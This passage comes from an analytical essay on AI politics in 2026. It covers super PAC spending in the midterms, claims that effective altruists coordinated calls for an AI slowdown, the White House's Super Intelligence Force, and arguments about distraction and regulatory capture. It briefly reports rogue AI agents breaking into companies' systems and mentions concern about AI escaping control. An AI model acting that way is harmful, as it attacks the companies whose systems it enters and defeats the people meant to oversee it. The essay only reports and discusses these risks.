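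The side that wanted stronger rules lost the New York race despite having nearly twice as much money from its main super PAC as its opponents had from theirs. Much of that money originally came from an AI company. The race therefore also doesn't fit the picture of a rich industry overwhelming a few worried activists.

### The November results

Leading the Future spent little on close races after the summer. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Cryptocurrency super PACs use a similar approach. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that they give fairly small sums to candidates who would have won anyway, which rewards loyalty and raises the committees' win rates.

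Competitive races are therefore more informative. The table combines figures from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Sataua, Stan and White, 2026) and includes the Bores primary for comparison.

| Race | Spending by groups for light regulation | Spending by groups for stronger rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
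| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None reported | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Flint conceded |
| Colorado 8th | None reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in his primary | Rutinel won |
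| Alabama 2nd | None reported | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The groups that wanted light regulation got the result they paid for in two of their five races, and their opponents did in three of six. But the Democrat won every November race in the table except Nebraska, where the Republican senator faced an independent. A national swing to the Democrats explains nearly all of this, and it defeated Republicans backed by Public First as well as those backed by Leading the Future.

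AI was an issue in some of these campaigns. Annie Andrews, who won in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. But voters can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity prices, so these votes are weak evidence about support for testing frontier models.

The industry's donors were disappointed. In October Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has a little over $20 million, and Hashim expects it to return with a more partisan plan for 2028. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, which gets some of its money from Coefficient Giving and is hardly neutral about this contest. However, the main sums they report come from official filings.

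### Did effective altruists coordinate the calls for a slowdown?

On 29 October the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published an investigation into the origins of the slowdown campaign. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges "a premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

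The case relies partly on timing. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. Later that day Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act. The staff letter followed on 28 July. Wang adds that both congressmen have accepted donations from Anthropic, which ranks second among Lieu's contributors and first among Obernolte's.

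American companies cannot give directly to candidates for Congress, so these donations must have come from Anthropic's employees or from a committee that collects their money. They suggest that people at Anthropic wanted a hearing from both parties, as people at most large companies do. The speed with which the bills followed the attack is more interesting, since at least one of them probably existed in some form beforehand. But lobbyists and legislators often keep a proposal ready until an event makes it popular.

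Wang's best evidence concerns the letter. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave it organisational support. Encode AI is the successor to Encode Justice, which had sponsored SB 1047, and its funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025.

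Other links are much weaker. Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley became a director. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. Wang calls its founder, Jason Crawford, an effective altruist, but Crawford is best known for arguing that the world needs more technological progress, so the connection is poor evidence of a plot to slow it down. Adler also gave money to Public First's Democratic committee in April. He and Hedley both used to work at OpenAI, which may explain their interest in a letter by AI company staff at least as well as any of these connections.

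The Stanford Review therefore shows that people and groups with ties to effective altruism helped organise the letter. Wang infers that a network planned the wider campaign and used the attack to gain influence. Part of this inference is reasonable, since people were recommending a slowdown before 21 July and naturally cited the attack once it had happened. But shared donors and past jobs can't establish a common plan. That would require messages or shared drafts connecting the non-profits to the congressmen and the company heads.

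The range of people who joined in is also evidence against a single organiser. Altman had little reason to help the movement after his dismissal in 2023, and Musk competes with Anthropic. Both could see for themselves that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's policy changed within weeks of his "hoax" remark. At the September lunch, the companies agreed to what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He had ordered the government to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy.

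Four officials lead it, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026):

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office.

They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

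None of the four leaders came from AI safety, and Michael had publicly attacked effective altruism three weeks earlier. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders gave Leading the Future $50 million. His old job does not prove that he shares their opinions, but people who object to Horizon's fellows on these grounds should also object to Kupor, since he has far more power than a fellow.

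The Force's first tasks were surprisingly close to what safety groups had asked for. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", meaning whether people can keep AI systems under control. It also told Michael to set up a way for companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning to AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The 120 days end in February 2027.

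The Super Intelligence Force's powers are much weaker than its language. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that it has no statutory authority. Clayton may let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work, but only if the government and others take part. A body run by the companies alone could easily adopt standards they already meet.

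Effective altruists can't claim much credit for the Force, because rogue agents had attacked real companies, the heads of the largest AI companies had asked for help, and an election was a month away. The movement may have contributed indirectly, because researchers it funded had spent years describing this kind of failure. The campaign against the movement evidently did not keep the subject off the government's agenda.

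### Public opinion and the two parties

The administration's campaign doesn't seem to have calmed the public, if that was its aim. In a Politico poll that Forlini reported on 23 September, 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so the fear was common well beyond the effective altruism movement. Forlini thinks hostility to AI grew after the attacks on effective altruism began. A single poll can't establish this, and the campaign was then only about ten days old. The hacking incidents or the warnings by company heads could also have caused any rise.

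Politicians in both parties have taken up the issue. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-sponsored Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, had called for a ban on superintelligent AI. Leading the Future, which had raised its money to discourage this kind of bill, spent $200,000 to support Moran. Hashim argues that the group's original position of overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard had become untenable.

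Some conservatives still treat AI rules as a left-wing project. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, bought an advertisement in Kansas warning that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit". The Republican it supported lost. Forlini reports a fear that attacks on effective altruism will break up the agreement between the parties. That could happen if Republican voters come to see every safety rule as the movement's work.

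Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). This will probably make it harder in 2027 to override state laws without replacing them with strong federal rules. Democrats will also need some Republican support for their own rules, because Trump can veto any bill they pass and it takes two thirds of both houses to overturn a veto.

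## Do these ties crowd out other concerns or protect large companies?

Many on the left think effective altruists' warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Sacks and other opponents of regulation think these warnings frighten governments into passing rules that protect large AI companies from smaller ones. Either criticism could be right even if the warnings are sincere.

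### The distraction argument

In June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, a Nature editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, quotes the editorial and disagrees with it. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender accused AI companies of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators towards imaginary dangers.

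Critics seldom set out the reasoning in full. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from articles and interviews:

1. Discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
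2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both of its causal premises are true. The first is that talk of extinction caused four things, which might have happened anyway. The second is that these things take attention away from present harms, which they would do only if the total attention paid to AI is roughly fixed.

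Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of this. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear. Their explanation is incomplete, because the same fear helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, and so may have increased investment indirectly.

People who doubt that existential risk crowds out other concerns have better evidence about politicians. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other faked content but vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent AI catastrophes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. Companies also still had to deal with present harms. Google paused image generation in Gemini in February 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate.

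Swoboda and colleagues concede that work on one AI risk may distract somewhat from another. For example, a company worried about discrimination might spend its money on cleaning its training data, which might do little to stop an AI from escaping control. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Readers can check the paper's examples, but a critic would probably have chosen different ones.

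### What extinction headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines and short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in subject but not in tone.

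Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group.

| Rating | February 2024: 3,000 Americans | May 2024: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | June 2024: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
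| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

The headlines made people more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about AI's immediate harms. In the June experiment, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

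The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in May, which very narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the drop, but it had no British participants, so the drop could be real in Britain. The paper's title therefore claims a little more than its results support.

Reading five headlines once is also very different from being exposed to a year of news coverage. More importantly, a survey of the public cannot show how legislators spend their time. A citizen can worry about both deepfakes and extinction without worrying less about either, but a committee has time for only a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, similarly accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but argues that they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding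 and expertise.

### Legislators' time and donors' money

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One was about journalism, one was about election deepfakes, three were about general rules and principles, and insiders testified at the last. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, testified at the second hearing. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause at that hearing, "I don't think it's going to happen."

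Fear of extinction therefore came up at these hearings but did not dominate them. Leach thinks the senators were distracted instead by industry witnesses' promises that AI would one day help to cure cancer and stop climate change. Senators repeated these promises with fewer qualifications. In Leach's view, the promises made present harms seem worth accepting.

The Bletchley summit fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the other covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that climate summits also leave air pollution and habitat loss to others. The defence works only if governments made a comparable effort on discrimination elsewhere.

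Donors have been more generous to AI safety than to work on AI's present harms. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, with no timetable. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for AI safety was for 2025 alone. But the safety money crowds out work on present harms only if its donors would otherwise have funded that work, and Moskovitz and Tuna would more likely have spent it on malaria nets.

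Foundations that already cared about present harms kept funding work on them after extinction risk became news. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years. Ford's previous grant to DAIR, in 2021, was $1 million over three years.

*Brainrot* (2026) makes the more specific complaint that company initiatives and technical research papers have set the priorities of AI safety, and that addiction to AI and the loss of human skills are overlooked as a result. A grant-maker could meet this objection by funding work on these harms as well as on extinction risk.

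### Separate research communities

A researcher's time is harder to share than a donor's money, and people who study AI's dangers mostly work in separate groups, on either safety or ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

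At these conferences, the two fields were almost the same size. This is some evidence that safety research has not crowded out ethics research. However, two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, and the study leaves out preprints and web forums, where much safety research appears.

Roytburg and Miller then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. Of these collaborations, 83.1 per cent were between authors in the same category. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields.

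Most of the second figure reflects how co-authorship works in general, since it fell only to 53 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had published work that touched both subjects. Even so, the fields are further apart than they would be by chance. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent in the shuffled networks.

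Safety and ethics research can both grow while ignoring each other, so their separation doesn't show that safety took people from ethics. The number of papers in the collection rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Testing whether safety drew people away would require following individual researchers to see who changed subject after which grant.

The two groups agree on more than the division suggests. *Views on AI aren't binary* points out that both distrust the companies and support many of the same policies. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that work on present problems, such as military misuse of AI, also reduces the longer-term danger. It gives the example of a flawed AI system that controls nuclear weapons and could kill millions without being superintelligent.

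### AlgorithmWatch's objection

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, rejects this hope of cooperation when it involves strict longtermists. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but object to calculating priorities by multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of future people.

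A one per cent chance of extinction counts as 1.3 trillion lost lives under the earlier estimate of 130 trillion future people. This is about 160 times the number of people now alive, so no present injustice can outweigh it. Loi and colleagues conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other." They add that the probabilities come from polls of experts rather than observed frequencies, and that the calculations leave out dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracy, which might then leave governments unable to cooperate against a catastrophe.

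This is a good objection to anyone who actually sets priorities by such calculations. It has less force against people who worry about AI's danger to those already alive.

Loi and colleagues also explain why companies might like longtermism. Profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't, so worrying about extinction costs a company nothing in the near term. That may be true of speeches about the risk, but laws to reduce it do impose costs, as most large companies' opposition to SB 1047 showed.

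The paper cites the Open Philanthropy fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office as evidence of influence. The fellow's position shows access to an important office, but to show that the fellow distracted Heinrich from present harms, the paper would also have to identify which ones he neglected as a result.

### The regulatory capture argument

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms may welcome strict regulation because it keeps competitors out. A later version of this idea, "Bootleggers and Baptists", takes its name from the preachers who wanted to ban alcohol sales on Sundays and the smugglers who profited from the bans. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, puts AI safety advocates in the role of the Baptists. The argument then runs:

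1. Warnings about extinction persuade governments to regulate AI strictly.
2. Strict rules burden small developers more than large ones.
3. Large companies use the warnings to obtain such rules.
4. Therefore the warnings help large companies at the public's expense.

The claim about the burden on small developers is the easiest to check, because it depends largely on whom each law covers. Checking the claims about warnings requires evidence of why governments and companies acted. Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because a rule can burden small firms and still be good for the public.

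*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence. The paper points out that capture can work in the opposite way from Stigler's model, when companies get rules that are too weak or no rules at all.

In early 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most worried about weak rules, and most did not think companies had already captured American policy. The sample was small, and a sceptic might also discount the finding a little because Wei was a technology policy fellow at RAND, which received Open Philanthropy money for technology policy training.

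### Which developers the thresholds cover

Three imaginary developers show how the size limits work. The first is an established company with $20 billion in annual revenue that spends $1 billion on training a model. The second is a start-up with $50 million in revenue that uses investors' money to spend $300 million on a model of similar power. The third is a start-up with $5 million in revenue that spends $5 million on training a small model. In the table, the two expensive models exceed the limits on computing power and capability in all four measures.

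| Measure | Main test of size | Established company | Well-funded start-up | Small start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | A very capable model that could threaten security | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | A model that costs over $100 million to train, with very high computing power | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | A frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue | Yes | Not the main duties | No |
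| New York RAISE Act | A frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue | Yes | Not the main duties | No |

The revenue figure for New York comes from The Paypers. Every measure covers the established companies OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and none covers small start-ups. A start-up that can spend $100 million on one training run can afford legal advice. The two enacted laws even exempt well-funded start-ups from their main duties, although a start-up's model may be just as dangerous as a large company's. An established company that wanted to keep out new rivals would ask for nearly the opposite.

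People who suspect capture can answer that much of the cost of obeying a law is fixed. If safety plans, incident reports and the staff to handle them cost any company $5 million a year, that would be 0.025 per cent of revenue for the established company but 1 per cent, forty times the share, for a rival that had just reached $500 million. The rival could presumably afford it. The same cost would be 10 per cent of revenue for the start-up with $50 million, so the start-up depends heavily on its exemption.

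Legislatures can lower thresholds later, and a fixed computing threshold also covers more developers as models grow. Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, so politicians may well want wider laws. But experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold in Europe so that the rules for advanced models would cover fewer models.

A law can also harm start-ups that are exempt from it. Many small firms build on open models that larger companies give away. If Meta had stopped releasing Llama for fear of liability under SB 1047, those firms would have lost a free product even though the law did not cover them. This seems a better argument against SB 1047 than the claim that its paperwork would burden start-ups.

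Licensing would threaten competition more. Under a scheme like the one Blumenthal proposed in 2023, a developer would need permission before going ahead. If the regulator took a year to decide, a large company could live on income from its existing products while a start-up ran out of money. None of the four measures in the table requires a licence, so people who fear the kind of regulatory capture Stigler described have more reason to oppose future licensing bills than these laws.

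Sam Altman told Blumenthal's subcommittee that a new law should not "stop the innovation from happening with smaller companies". Leach treats this as a familiar way for large firms to benefit from the appeal of small ones. That may have been Altman's motive, but the state laws that OpenAI later supported spared small companies.

The history of state legislation fits capture through weak rules somewhat better, since companies fought SB 1047 and some of them accepted the weaker SB 53. But an ordinary compromise after a veto would look much the same, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about whether the weaker law harms the public. The AI safety groups campaigned for the stronger bill, so in this dispute they were resisting this kind of capture.

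### Who gets heard

Companies have other ways to influence rules, especially when officials depend on them for information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed American rules and requests for information about AI. Businesses sent the most comments, 709. In comments of equal length, however, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

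Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Companies may not need to rely on comments, since they can also lobby in private. Their trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so firms may leave the careful arguments to the associations. The study groups all civil society organisations together, so it can't show whether AI safety groups crowded out civil rights groups.

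Individuals also comment on AI policy, but it is unclear whether officials consider their comments. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia. In the American consultation, which concerned models with downloadable weights, individuals sent 74 per cent of the 326 comments and firms sent 9 per cent. They found little sign that officials in any of the three countries responded to the comments. Tran and colleagues had excluded more than 10,000 short comments, most of them from individuals, which is partly why businesses are so prominent in their figures.

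Witnesses at hearings get more attention than people who fill in a web form. Leach counts ten industry representatives at the six Senate hearings but gives the total number of witnesses as 16 in one place and 21 in another. Industry's share was therefore either 63 or 48 per cent, which is large either way.

The press also relies heavily on companies as sources. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, cite an analysis in which 67 per cent of the New York Times's quotations about AI came from representatives of technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society. In their own study of 100 news articles, they identified 249 instances of 27 "capture mechanisms", such as lobbying and contentious interpretations of the law. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at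 stake.

None of these is a warning about extinction. The articles came from the weeks around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits, including Bletchley, according to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the AI Accountability Lab's summary of the study. If fear of extinction were the companies' main tool, it should have been easy to find in those articles. But Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture occurs, and news articles miss whatever companies say in private.

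*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why AI regulation is prone to capture by the companies it covers. The technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise ask those companies for it. Donor-funded fellows and think tanks give officials someone else to ask, but they may also bring what Wei and colleagues call cultural capture, in which officials and industry share assumptions, social networks or respect for the same people. A fellow who expects AI to transform the world might believe a company's predictions more readily than a trade union's lawyer would. Nobody has yet compared the advice the two would give a senator on the same bill.
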